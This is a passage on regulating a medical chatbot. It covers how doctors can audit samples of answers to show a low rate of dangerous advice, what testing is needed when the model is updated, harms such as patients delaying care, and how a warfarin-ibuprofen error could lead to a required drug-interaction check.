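The limit on dangerous answers can be performance-based because the product has one main use and doctors can usually recognise dangerous advice. To show that the chatbot meets the limit, doctors would have to review 30,000 answers without finding a dangerous one, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per answer. If they noticed only 80 per cent of dangerous answers, they would need to review 37,500. This is expensive but feasible for a product that thousands of patients use. The regulator should choose the answers and the doctors, and the company should pay through a common fund, as in the Gujarat audit trial.

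The company could not repeat the full review for every update. A review of 3,000 answers would take about 100 hours, and if it found no dangerous answers, the rate of such answers would probably be below one in 1,000. A review of that size could catch a large deterioration but not a small one, so the company's own testing plan has to cover small ones. The developer must also warn the company before changing the underlying model, since an update could invalidate months of testing.

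Some harms would not show up in any single answer. Patients might put off seeing a doctor because the chatbot is always reassuring, even though each reply looks sensible. The hospital could check whether serious illnesses are diagnosed later in patients who use the chatbot than in similar patients who don't.

As the regulator learns more, it can move a hazard from one type of rule to another. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a medical chatbot about back pain, and the chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. A pharmacist notices the mistake and reports it. The company investigates, as its plan requires, and finds a dozen similar mistakes with other drugs. The regulator could then require every medical chatbot to check its suggestions against a database of drug interactions.
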